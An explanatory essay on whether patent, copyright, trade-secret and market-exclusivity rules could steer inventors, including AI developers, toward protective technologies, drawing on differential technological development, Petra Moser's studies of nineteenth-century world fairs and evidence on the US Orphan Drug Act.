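# Intellectual property rules as a lever for differential technological development

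## How intellectual property rules can change what gets invented

Intellectual property rights let people control the use of what they have invented, written or kept secret. Governments grant these rights mainly to encourage invention in general, with little regard to whether a given invention makes the world safer. Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by steering development so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The practical question is whether a government could write its patent, copyright and trade secret rules so that inventors, and AI developers in particular, put more effort into protective technologies and less into dangerous ones.

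### Differential technological development

The term "differential technological development" comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a philosopher's survey of threats to human survival. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably build it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. He expected people to evade bans on anything that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that replicates itself in the wild. Bostrom thought governments could still affect the speed of development and perhaps its sequence, so he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the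 hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg uses vaccines to illustrate why the order of inventions matters. There was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and had they come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, divide the technologies worth advancing into three types. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as code locks on American nuclear weapons did from the 1960s, although Sandberg notes that the military may have set the codes to all zeros. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes do the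 same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in the early 2010s. They wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, as quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a more recent version of the same name. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to central authorities.

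The main objection is that nobody can sort technologies reliably. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now class it that way. He finds that well-informed people disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. A shield against long-range missiles protects a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, while others see it as a way for one reckless actor to alter everyone's climate.

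Many AI technologies have both protective and harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Even research on making AI models resist manipulation, which is close to the centre of AI safety, could be misused. The forum post *Beyond defensive technology* imagines a dictator whose subjects can no longer trick his surveillance models. Incentives may also speed up some kinds of research more than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-driven research will speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure.

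The strategy can still be useful. Even Nielsen considers flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clear cases, and recommends repeated, independent re-evaluation of the rest. Sandbrink and colleagues say the strategy requires that someone can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. But repeated re-evaluation suits a research funder, who can change course next year, better than a legislature. An intellectual property rule has to describe the favoured class of inventions in advance, in words that examiners and courts will apply for decades, and "AI safety technology" is hard to define.

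A second objection is that intellectual property rules may do little to delay a technology. If Bostrom is right that people get around bans, they should get around weaker measures more easily. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too early, since a door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg reviewed many attempted bans and found none that worked completely. They worked best where the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one body could decide and enforce. They worked badly against things that are cheap, portable and in demand. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, for example, failed largely because code is so easy to share. Sandberg also found that bans affect research and commercialisation more than technologies themselves, because researchers and firms mostly want to stay within the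 law. Intellectual property rules also act through commercialisation, so they can influence a company that answers to investors but have little effect on an army or a criminal.

### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and market exclusivity

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. It applies only in the country that grants it. The US government guide *What is a Patent* says the inventor receives this right "in exchange for public disclosure". The application has to explain the invention well enough for others to make and use it, and after the patent expires anyone may do so unless another patent prevents it.

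The USPTO, the US patent office, stresses that a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others, and that whether the owner may use the invention depends on other people's patents and on the rest of the law. A patent on a nerve agent, for example, would not entitle its owner to make any of it. More importantly here, refusing a patent does not ban the invention. The inventor may go on making it, and so may everybody else, because nobody holds a patent that could be used to sue copyists. For a dangerous invention that already exists, refusal can therefore make copying easier.

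Copyright controls the copying of original works, including books, photographs and computer programs. It arises as soon as the author fixes the work in a lasting form, and in the United States it generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. It gives little control over technology because it protects only expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* explains that it never protects ideas, methods or systems. A programmer may not copy a rival's code but may write new code that does the same thing. Even expression has exceptions. The best known is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission, judged case by case. For AI, copyright matters mostly in training, because developers train models on enormous numbers of copied works.

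A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. No office grants it, and it has no fixed term; Coca-Cola has guarded its formula since 1886. The law punishes theft, espionage and breach of confidence, but it allows competitors to discover the same thing independently or by buying the product and reverse-engineering it. According to the USPTO's *Intellectual Property Toolkit*, a secret cannot be recovered once it is lost. Firms often patent what a rival could see in the product and keep their software code and data secret.

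Market exclusivity is a period in which a regulator will not approve a competing product, whether or not a patent exists. US drug law uses it heavily. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* gives the main periods as five years for a new chemical entity, three for certain new clinical studies and seven, under the Orphan Drug Act, for a drug against a rare disease. The period starts when the regulator approves the drug, whereas a patent's term is counted from filing, so years of testing use up part of the patent but none of the exclusivity. Market exclusivity only works where every seller needs a regulator's approval.

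### When exclusivity pays for an invention

Economists justify all these rights by a gap in costs. Most inventions, as Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Markets for Innovation*, put it, cost far more to develop than to imitate, so in an open market the imitators would push the price down before the inventor had recovered the outlay. Exclusivity postpones that moment. A firm deciding whether to start a project can compare what the postponement is worth with what the project costs, and should invest if

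p · π · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r > C

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, π the yearly profit while the firm has the market to itself, r the rate at which it discounts future money, T the years of exclusivity, and C the cost. A dollar that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, and adding up these values over T years gives the fraction (1 − e^(−rT)) / r. The formula assumes that profits begin at once and stop when exclusivity ends, so it understates the return on some inventions and overstates it for those that need a decade of testing.

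Suppose a project is certain to succeed (p = 1), costs $60 million and would earn $10 million a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent. Seven years of exclusivity are worth about $50 million, so the firm drops the project. Twelve years are worth about $70 million, so it goes ahead. The project breaks even at a little over nine years. Each extra year adds less value because its earnings arrive later. The eighth year adds about $4.7 million, and the twenty-first only about $1.3 million.

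If customers would pay only enough for a profit of $1 million a year, even permanent exclusivity would be worth only $10 million, too little to justify a project that costs $60 million. At that cost, the firm needs a profit of at least $6 million a year before the length of protection makes any difference, or $12 million if the chance of success is one in two. Exclusivity can increase the profit from existing demand, but it cannot create demand. This seriously limits its usefulness for protective technologies, because much of their benefit goes to people who never buy them. For example, a company that installs a better monitor on its AI system pays the whole price, while the strangers whom the monitor protects pay nothing.

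Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) provides the best-known evidence that research follows market size. They used the ageing of the American baby boom, which changed the number of likely customers for each type of drug for reasons unrelated to science. A simple correlation between sales and research would prove little, because better drugs also win larger markets. They estimated the potential market for each type of drug by holding each age group's drug use fixed while population and incomes changed, and then counted drug approvals. Over about thirty years, new drugs for the young became rarer and new drugs for the middle-aged became more common. A 1 percent increase in the size of the potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

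Innovation grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, which rose by about 4 percent with each 1 percent rise in the potential market. That is why the response to the potential market looks implausibly strong. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the extra drugs may have been less useful than the average one. Their theoretical model assumes that patents never expire (T is infinite in the formula above). It also has the same threshold: firms do no research on a drug if its discounted profit is less than the cost of finding it. Drug companies are a favourable case because they can aim research at a chosen disease, so the effect may be weaker in software or AI.

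### Four ways a rule can steer

A government that wants to redirect invention can grant a stronger right to the technologies it favours. American law does this by adding five years to certain exclusivity periods for new antibiotics. The extension raises T in the formula, but it changes decisions only for projects within a certain range of costs. In the example above, moving from seven years to twelve makes projects that cost between about $50 million and $70 million worth pursuing. Cheaper projects would have gone ahead anyway, so the public pays monopoly prices on them for five more years without getting any extra invention. A stronger right can also slow later inventors, who may need a licence for the ideas they build on. The NBER, an American economics research organisation, teaches this as the difference between intellectual property and a subsidy, because intellectual property raises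 the reward for research but can also raise its cost.

A government can refuse intellectual property rights for technologies it considers dangerous. Refusal lowers the expected profit, and it should deter investors most where development is expensive and imitation is cheap. It changes little where a firm can rely on secrecy or a head start, or where a state is paying for military reasons, because those projects did not depend on protection. It may also help the technology spread, since anyone is free to copy what does get invented. Whether refusal slows or spreads a dangerous technology therefore depends on how many people would build it without protection.

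A third possibility is for patent owners to attach conditions to their licences. A patent licence is a promise not to sue, and the owner can limit that promise to certain uses or users. An owner who cares about misuse can therefore act as a kind of private regulator without new legislation. This power lasts only as long as the patent, applies only where the patent was granted, and depends on the owner being willing to go to court. It also does not bind the US government, which, according to the USPTO, may use any patented invention without permission as long as it pays compensation.

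The last lever is disclosure. Patents spread knowledge while trade secrets hold it back, so any rule that makes one more attractive than the other changes how fast techniques spread. Governments can also intervene directly, by ordering that a patent application stay secret or by requiring firms to reveal what they would rather withhold. Publication helps dangerous methods reach every developer as well as safety methods, so somebody has to judge beforehand which is which. Sandberg gives an example of that judgment going badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev was working on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and the military censors saw no reason to keep the work out of the open literature. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

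## Nineteenth-century countries without patent laws

One way to learn whether patent law changes what people invent is to look at countries that had no patents. Economists mostly measure invention by counting patents, which doesn't work for these countries. For *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003), the economic historian Petra Moser instead used the catalogues of two world fairs, London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 and Philadelphia's Centennial Exhibition of 1876. Exhibitors showed their work whether or not they had patented it or could have done so at home. A typical entry includes the exhibitor's name and home town, a short description of the invention and a mention of the patent if there was one.

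Moser counted 32,952 exhibits and sorted them by industry. Her main tests use 14,935 of them, from twelve northern European countries in 1851 and ten in 1876. She limited these tests to northern Europe because she could check how committees there chose their exhibits, and because the countries had similar climates, cultures and religions.

Switzerland had no patent law in 1851 or 1876 and did not adopt a full one until 1907. In 1851, Denmark had only rudimentary protection for certain manufacturing processes. The Netherlands had patents in 1851 but abolished them in 1869, so it had none in 1876. Most of the others granted patents for 10 to 15 years. These differences mattered more than they would today because inventors depended largely on the law at home. Patenting abroad was prohibitively expensive, and almost every government discriminated against foreign applicants.

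### Inventing where secrets last

Moser expected inventors without patents to favour fields where they could rely on secrecy. In her model, inventors weigh a patent's fixed term against the risk that a secret will leak. Let s be the chance that a secret survives another year. Leaving out discounting and obsolescence, which Moser's model includes, a secret yields on average

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

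years of profit, against T years from a patent. If a secret has a one in ten chance of leaking each year, it lasts 10 years on average and a 15-year patent is better. If the chance is one in twenty, the secret lasts 20 years and the inventor does better without the patent.

Abolishing patents sets the patent term, T, to zero. An inventor who can keep an invention secret loses nothing, but the inventor of a machine that any buyer can take apart keeps only the first year's profit and may decide to work on something else.

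Scientific instruments, including watches, optical instruments and barometers, made up 27 percent of Swiss exhibits at the Crystal Palace and 23 percent of Danish ones. Bavaria came next with 14 percent, and Britain had 8 percent. The table gives Moser's estimates of each industry's share of exhibits, adjusted for population and income per head. The second column gives the proportion of English exhibits in 1851 whose catalogue entry mentioned a patent.

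| Industry | English exhibits with a patent, 1851 | Share without patent law, 1851 | Share with patent law, 1851 | Share without patent law, 1876 | Share with patent law, 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments | 8.6% | 28.6% | 7.3% | 18.5% | 6.2% |
| Food processing | 9.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 15.8% |
| Chemicals | 11.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Machinery | 22.5% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
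| Textiles | 8.2% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Mining and minerals | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Other manufactures | 12.0% | 17.4% | 34.1% | 8.7% | 24.3% |

Instruments fit the theory well. Few English instrument makers used patents, and there is good evidence that secrecy worked for the Swiss. Twelve experts from the German commission at the Crystal Palace tried and failed to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs. Some Geneva watchmakers let nobody into their workrooms, not even the people who brought them work. Another group, in the Vallée de Joux, agreed to take no apprentices and kept that agreement from 1823 to 1840.

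The other industries fit the secrecy explanation less well. Chemical makers could also hide their methods, yet countries without patents had a smaller share of chemicals in both 1851 and 1876. This is harder to explain given Moser's later figures for Britain in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, which show that fewer than 5 percent of chemical exhibits had patents, a lower rate than for instruments. Food processing is supposed to be the second field where secrecy worked, but the countries without patents had a smaller share of it in 1851 and a larger share only in 1876. Machinery should have suffered most from the lack of patents, but it was slightly more common in those countries in 1851 and slightly less common in 1876. Mining has a simpler explanation, since Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands had little coal or iron. The evidence for the secrecy explanation therefore comes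 mostly from instruments, with some support from food processing.

### Why the fairs are evidence about direction

Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased total invention. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, more than any other visiting country in her sample except Belgium. Denmark sent 37, near the median. In her simplest regression, countries without patents exhibited fewer inventions, but the difference faded once she controlled for population and other characteristics.

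This is weak evidence that patents have no effect on the amount of invention. All the countries without patents were small, and Moser acknowledges that adjusting for population may hide some of the effect of the law. The lack of patents also removes a reward for inventing at home but lets local firms freely copy foreign inventions and build on them, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

The number of exhibits also depended on many things besides invention. Zorina Khan (2014), in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, points out that Britain and its dependencies supplied 53 percent of the exhibitors in London in 1851, but only 15 percent at the Paris exhibition four years later, where France and its dependencies supplied half. A decline in British inventiveness is unlikely to explain such a large drop in four years.

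Each industry's share of a country's exhibits is a more reliable measure than the total number of exhibits. If distance or cost halves the number of exhibits a country sends in every industry, the proportion of watches stays the same. Shares are misleading only when an obstacle affects some industries more than others. Transport costs might have reduced exhibits of heavy equipment more than others, but many exhibitors sent models instead, including 88 of the 194 British exhibitors in civil engineering and building. Shares are also more useful for studying differential technological development, because the strategy depends on which technologies arrive first.

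### Objections to the comparison

Moser's data include almost 15,000 exhibits, but patent law varied only between countries, and she has only 22 observations of countries. Four of these are of countries without patents, and two of those four are Switzerland. Denmark, with 1.5 million people, sent 37 exhibits per million, or about 55 in total, so the 23 percent in scientific instruments comes to about 13 objects. Moser thinks it remarkable that mountainous Switzerland and maritime Denmark had such similar exhibits, and her statistical test found no significant difference between their profiles. With so few Danish exhibits, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

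Small countries may also specialise in instruments for reasons unrelated to patents. A firm with a small home market has good reason to make light, valuable goods for export and to avoid machinery that is profitable only on a large scale. Moser's regressions adjust for population, but no large country lacked patent laws and could serve as a comparison.

Swiss watchmaking dates back to 1685, when France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants. But Moser argues that Paris and London led the trade until the second quarter of the nineteenth century, when Swiss watchmaking grew quickly in towns where it was fairly new. That makes the older history less important as an explanation, but it does not show that patent law was the cause. She mentions no change in Swiss patent law at that point that could explain the timing.

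Causation could also run the other way, if countries reject patents because their industries do well without them. In the 1880s Swiss chemical and textile firms opposed a patent law that would have restricted their use of foreign processes. When Switzerland did pass a patent law, it covered only inventions that could be represented by a physical model, which excluded nearly all of chemistry. Moser considers reverse causation less of a problem in 1851, when patent laws depended more on politics and legal tradition than on lobbying.

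Khan doubts that exhibits measure invention. Exhibitors may have wanted publicity, old products could appear beside new ones, and juries often cared more about workmanship than novelty. The last point is a problem for Moser because her result depends on a category that includes watches, and a beautifully made watch need not contain a new idea. Moser answers that committees admitted fewer than 30 percent of applicants to the Crystal Palace. Applicants had to explain what was new about their product. She agrees that smaller regional fairs, such as the Massachusetts ones Khan studied, chose their exhibits less carefully.

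Inventors of easily copied machines may also have stayed away for fear of imitation, which would exaggerate the share of secretive trades, but there is little sign of this. Exhibitors at the Crystal Palace could get cheap, quick registration against copying, and only about 500 used it. Some exhibitors threatened to stay away from an exhibition in Zurich unless Switzerland adopted patents, but only 50 out of 5,000 withdrew, though that count leaves out anyone who never applied.

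The Dutch abolition of 1869 looks like a better test because it allows a comparison of the same country before and after a change in the law. The abolition resulted from a political victory by the free-trade party, not from what Dutch inventors were doing. Food processing grew from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 36 percent in 1876, although Moser also gives the later figure as 33 and 37 percent.

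Food's share also rose in countries with patents, from 4 percent to about 16 percent by Moser's estimates. In a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in an affected group against the change in an unaffected one, the Dutch rise was larger in percentage points, at 25 against 12, but smaller in proportion. The Dutch share slightly more than tripled, while the share elsewhere almost quadrupled. The Netherlands had also been without patents for only seven of the 25 years. The abolition adds a little support to Moser's argument, but much less than the raw Dutch figures suggest.

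Margarine is one example of what happened without patents. The French chemist Mège Mouriès explained his process to Dutch manufacturers because he thought his French patent protected him. It had no force in the Netherlands, where the firms of Jurgens and Van den Bergh began making margarine in 1871. Van den Bergh later developed a less unpleasant version and kept the method secret. Jurgens tried to discover it through chemical analysis and by getting information from Van den Bergh's workers, but had still not succeeded in 1905.

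### Chemistry becomes easier to copy

A change within the chemical industry provides stronger evidence for the mechanism. In the middle of the nineteenth century, chemists had only crude tools for analysing a competitor's product, and all attempts to copy valuable dyes such as indigo failed. Analysis then improved greatly, helped by Dmitri Mendeleev's publication of the periodic table in 1869. If chemists had been avoiding patents because they could rely on secrecy, they should then have started to use them.

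American chemists patented more of their inventions as advances in chemistry made secrets harder to keep. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012) covers more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from fairs between 1851 and 1915. None of the American chemical exhibits had a patent in 1851, but 5 percent did in 1876, 19 percent in 1893 and 20 percent in 1915. Over the same period, the rate for manufacturing machinery stayed between 44 and 49 percent. Buyers had always been able to take a machine apart, so advances in chemistry did not make machines any easier to copy. A general enthusiasm for patents, or a friendlier patent office, should have raised both rates.

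Differences in the law seem to have mattered less. A British patent in 1851 cost at least £100, several times the average yearly income, while an American one was much cheaper. Yet the American patenting rate was less than five percentage points higher, and the industries where inventors used or avoided patents were the same in both countries. In Britain, 89 percent of exhibits in 1851 had no patent. These figures show which inventors wanted patents, but not whether the law changed their choice of research. The evidence on that question is still the comparison between countries.

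The turn to patents may also have changed where people invented. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American innovation became less geographically concentrated after chemical patenting rose. Chemical production did not spread out similarly, and invention in manufacturing machinery stayed as concentrated as before.

Her explanation is that patents make inventors more willing to share what they know. The English inventor Robert Ransome began advertising his plough-shares only after patenting them in 1803. Without patents, people could go to extremes to protect a local secret. In the seventeenth century, silk weavers in Bologna hanged a man for telling Venetian weavers about a new silk-twisting machine.

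Chemists everywhere could learn from advances in chemistry, so those advances could have spread invention even without patents, and Moser says the question needs more evidence. If she is right that patenting helped spread invention, a rule that persuades inventors to patent their secrets will also help people in more places build on them.

### Technologies delivered as a remote service

Patent law matters most when people can learn how a product works by examining it. Drewsen & Sons, a Danish exhibitor at the Crystal Palace, showed paper glazed by a machine it had built but kept the machine secret. Visitors could not learn how to build the machine by examining the paper.

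Customers of a remote service are in the same position as those visitors. The provider runs the technology on its own premises and gives customers only the results, as AI companies do when they sell access to a model over the internet. If Moser's mechanism carries over, refusing patents would do little to discourage such a service, because the provider can rely on secrecy, and offering stronger patents would do little to encourage it, because the provider would have to publish the method. Refusing patents could seriously harm a firm that sells a device or program that buyers can inspect. Weaker patents would therefore tend to push developers towards remote services.

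This holds only while the method stays secret. Employees can take it to a competitor, and competitors may learn to work it out from the product, as chemists eventually did with dyes. Patents would then become more attractive.

Moser's mechanism also selects inventions by how easy they are to hide, which need not be related to how dangerous they are. Abolishing patents on AI would favour the methods developers could best conceal. This could hold back safety technologies in particular, because outsiders often need to examine a safety tool before they can trust it.

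## The Orphan Drug Act and research on rare diseases

The US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to persuade companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. People call these orphan drugs because companies had so often abandoned them. The Act was a deliberate attempt to steer innovation, unlike the Dutch abolition of patents in 1869, which was not meant to steer inventors towards food processing.

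The Orphan Drug Act was meant to address the fixed costs of drug development, which are about as high for a rare disease as for a common one, even though far fewer patients will need the drug. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) describes a congressional survey from just before the law, which found that companies sometimes held promising drugs for rare diseases without developing them, because they couldn't patent them or because trials would cost too much for such a small market.

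### What the law offers

A company that wins approval for an orphan drug gets seven years of market exclusivity. During that time, the FDA may not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease unless the competitor's version is clinically superior. The FDA may still approve a different drug for that disease, so the protection is narrower than that of a good patent. The law also created a tax credit worth half of what a company spends on clinical trials. Congress cut the credit to 25 percent in 2017, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). The FDA also waives its application fees and awards 12 to 15 research grants a year.

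In the investment formula given earlier, exclusivity can raise T, the years of protection, while the credit lowers C, the cost. Seven years of exclusivity, worth about $50 million, would not be enough on their own to justify the project that costs $60 million and would earn $10 million a year. If two-thirds of the cost goes on clinical trials, roughly the share Yin gives for drug development, a 50 percent credit on the $40 million of trials reduces the total cost to $40 million, and the firm goes ahead. A 25 percent credit reduces it to $50 million, and the firm roughly breaks even. A drug for a disease that would bring in only $1 million a year would lose money with either credit.

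Congress first defined a rare disease as one so infrequent that nobody could reasonably expect American sales to cover the cost of the drug. In economic terms that was the right test, but companies found it difficult and expensive to prove that a drug would lose money. In 1984 Congress changed the definition so that any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients qualifies, and the old test now applies only to more common diseases. The FDA accepted one drug as an orphan in 1983 and 40 in 1984. Government inspectors later called the threshold arbitrary and traced it to estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis, which now affects more than 200,000 Americans.

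### Trials before and after the law

Supporters of the Orphan Drug Act usually judge it by the number of drugs approved. *A Primer on the Orphan Drug Market* (Winegarden, 2012), a think-tank paper that defends the law, reports that the FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before 1983 and 362 between 1983 and 2010. The figure of 10 may be too low. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphans. It also lists other changes that would have helped increase approvals, including the growth of biotechnology, faster FDA reviews and new federal grants for small companies.

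Comparing orphan drugs with other drugs helps separate the Act's effect from general trends in drug development. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2009), in *Does Misery Love Company?*, found that the numbers of orphan drugs and other drugs grew at about the same rate from 1979 to 1983. By 1998, there were more than five times as many orphan drugs as in 1979, but fewer than twice as many other drugs.

Yin made a closer comparison by counting new clinical trials, because a decision to start a trial reflects that year's incentives, whereas an approval reflects decisions made long before. He took his diseases from a list that a non-profit organisation published soon after the law passed and then hardly changed, so companies could not have added to it by defining new diseases. On that list, 1,023 diseases stayed below 200,000 patients from 1981 to 1994. He compared them with another 148 that were uncommon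 but always above that threshold. The averages below come from his yearly counts.

| Diseases | New trials per year, 1981–83 | New trials per year, 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11.3 | 72.3 | 6.4 times |
| 148 more common diseases | 19.3 | 70.1 | 3.6 times |

The number of trials for the more common diseases also grew, without help from the law. If trials for rare diseases had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 41 a year after 1984. There were 72, which is 76 percent more. By this simple calculation, the law accounts for about half of the increase. Yin's regression estimates the effect at 68 percent.

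The estimate assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law, but their growth rates differed beforehand. Trials for rare diseases rose from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983, while trials in the comparison group rose from 15 to 24. If rare diseases were already catching up, 68 percent is too high. However, a gradual trend would not produce the jump in rare-disease trials to 38 in 1984, the year of the new threshold, when trials in the comparison group fell slightly.

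Yin also looked at six diseases, including AIDS, that grew past 200,000 patients and lost their orphan status. New trials for them fell by about 30 percent relative to trials for similar diseases. The sample is small, but the comparison does not rely on data from the three years before the law.

He mentions another possible bias. Companies may have moved money from the more common diseases to the rare ones, which would exaggerate the effect on total research. This matters less for differential technological development, because moving effort from one field to another is part of the aim.

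In the first three years, new trials for rare diseases were 182 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and the effect then fell by more than half. For the rarest diseases, the effect was mostly a short burst, which Yin attributes to companies finishing drugs they had already shelved, while for diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients it was larger and continued. The published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008), keeps this conclusion, and the passage Winegarden quotes from it gives an average effect of 69 percent.

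The contrast between the rarest diseases and the rest is less certain than the average effect. Only nine diseases in the working paper have between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and Yin could not statistically rule out that the two groups responded in the same way. Later data point in the same direction, though. Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2021), in *R&D and market size*, counted how often the FDA accepted drugs as orphans between 1983 and 2016, and estimated that the gap between the most and least common orphan diseases was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than in the law's first decade.

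The law probably helped patients with rare diseases, though most of the fall in early deaths had other causes. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel compared 479 medical conditions before and after the law. In 1979, 21 percent of deaths from a fairly rare condition came before the age of 55, compared with 13 percent for a fairly common one. By 1998 the figures were 16 and 11 percent, narrowing the gap from eight points to five. Early deaths fell faster for conditions where doctors prescribed more orphan drugs, but for a condition with average orphan drug use, the extra fall was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, out of an overall decline of 6.7.

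### Common diseases cut into rare ones

The 200,000-patient threshold gave companies a reason to define diseases more narrowly. By June 2003 the FDA had accepted 1,228 drugs as orphans, and 40 percent were for conditions missing from Yin's list because they were subdivisions of older diseases. One was Spheramine, a treatment for the late stages of Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is common, but fewer than 200,000 Americans had it at that stage.

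Some subdivisions of a disease make medical sense, because a drug may work only for patients with a certain gene or at a certain stage. But doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses. A company could therefore test its drug on a small subgroup, collect the tax credit and sell the drug to everyone with the disease. Yin calls this balkanization. He uses Spheramine to illustrate how it could work, but does not show that its maker planned it.

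Companies gain nothing from subdividing a disease that is already rare, so Yin looked at diseases with too many patients to qualify. After a disease passed the threshold of 200,000 patients, trials for its qualifying subgroups almost quadrupled, while trials for the whole disease fell. Companies also subdivided diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients more than they did larger ones. This fits the theory that companies subdivide diseases when it is profitable, because the law forbids them to advertise unapproved uses, and they lose more sales from that restriction when most of the market is outside the approved subgroup.

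Prescription data are consistent with this. Doctors prescribed drugs approved for a subdivision of a common disease about four times as often as other orphan drugs approved for equally small groups of patients. These drugs were also less likely to contain a new active ingredient or to get the priority review that the FDA reserves for marked improvements. But one test was inconclusive, because Yin found no statistically significant difference when he directly compared subdivisions of common and rare diseases before and after the law.

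Overall, he estimates that balkanization accounts for about 25 percent of the trials the law induced. At least 10 percent of the induced trials were only relabelled, meaning companies would have run them anyway for the broader disease. The remaining 15 percent were new research, but on drugs with markets large enough that they should not have needed the subsidy. He also estimates that about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs approved by then were real improvements for genuine subgroups, roughly as many as he attributes to balkanization.

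The original test, whether a drug would be unprofitable, measured what Congress cared about but was hard to apply. The patient count is easy to apply, but companies can meet it on paper even with a drug that would be profitable. Lawmakers writing any orphan-style law for AI would have to make the same choice. Yin suggests charging companies a fee once an orphan drug's sales outside its approved use pass a threshold, though he notes that this would also discourage them from finding real new uses.

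### Exclusivity or subsidy?

Yin models the law as a tax credit. He leaves out exclusivity because it protects less than a patent does and companies can patent most orphan drugs. But he cannot separate their effects with his data, because diseases below the threshold qualified for the credit, the exclusivity and the grants at the same time. His 68 percent estimate therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

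The FDA has described exclusivity as the incentive that companies seek most. Patent records make that hard to explain, because exclusivity often adds no time to the protection that patents already give. *Evaluating The Impact Of The Orphan Drug Act's Seven-Year Market Exclusivity Period* (Sarpatwari, Beall and colleagues) compared the two forms of protection for drugs approved from 1985 to 2014. *Market Exclusivity is not What Attracts Orphan Drug Investment, Research Finds* (Brennan 2018) reports that exclusivity outlasted the patents for only a third of these drugs, and that the share fell from 50 percent in the first decade to 18 percent in the last. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues calculated that exclusivity lengthened protection for new orphan drugs by an average of 0.8 years, to 11.7 years.

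In the example above, 0.8 years at the end of an 11.7-year monopoly are worth about $2.6 million to the firm when it decides. The original tax credit was worth $20 million and the reduced one is worth $10 million. The credit also arrives earlier, and a firm can claim it for trials that fail.

Exclusivity did little for the typical orphan drug, but it mattered much more for a minority. In the sample that Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues analysed, about a third of new orphan drugs had no listed patent, compared with a tenth of other new drugs. A new chemical gets five years of exclusivity whatever it treats, so the orphan rule adds only two. The rule adds most when an old compound that is no longer patentable turns out to work against a rare disease. Some of the drugs that companies had not brought to market before 1983 were unpatentable, so exclusivity may have been decisive for them.

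A company can use the tax credit only against taxes it owes. Start-ups without profits can carry it forward for up to 20 years, but that doesn't help them pay for current trials. Almost two-thirds of the companies and institutions with an orphan drug had only one, and for the small firms among them, exclusivity may be more useful than the credit for attracting investors.

Exclusivity also does little where no competitor wants to enter. Bagley and colleagues found that among drugs approved between 1985 and 2010, about half of the non-orphan drugs faced generic competition by the end of 2017, but only 27 percent of the orphan drugs did. A market can be too small to attract a second manufacturer even when no legal barriers remain.

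The evidence therefore suggests, though only indirectly, that the subsidy was the main cause of the early increase. The 2017 tax change offers a cleaner test because Congress halved the credit but kept the seven years of exclusivity. Ameet Sarpatwari told Brennan that he expected the cut to make little difference, because orphan drugs are cheaper and faster to develop than other drugs and sell at higher prices. If he is right, the credit no longer does much to encourage orphan drug development either.

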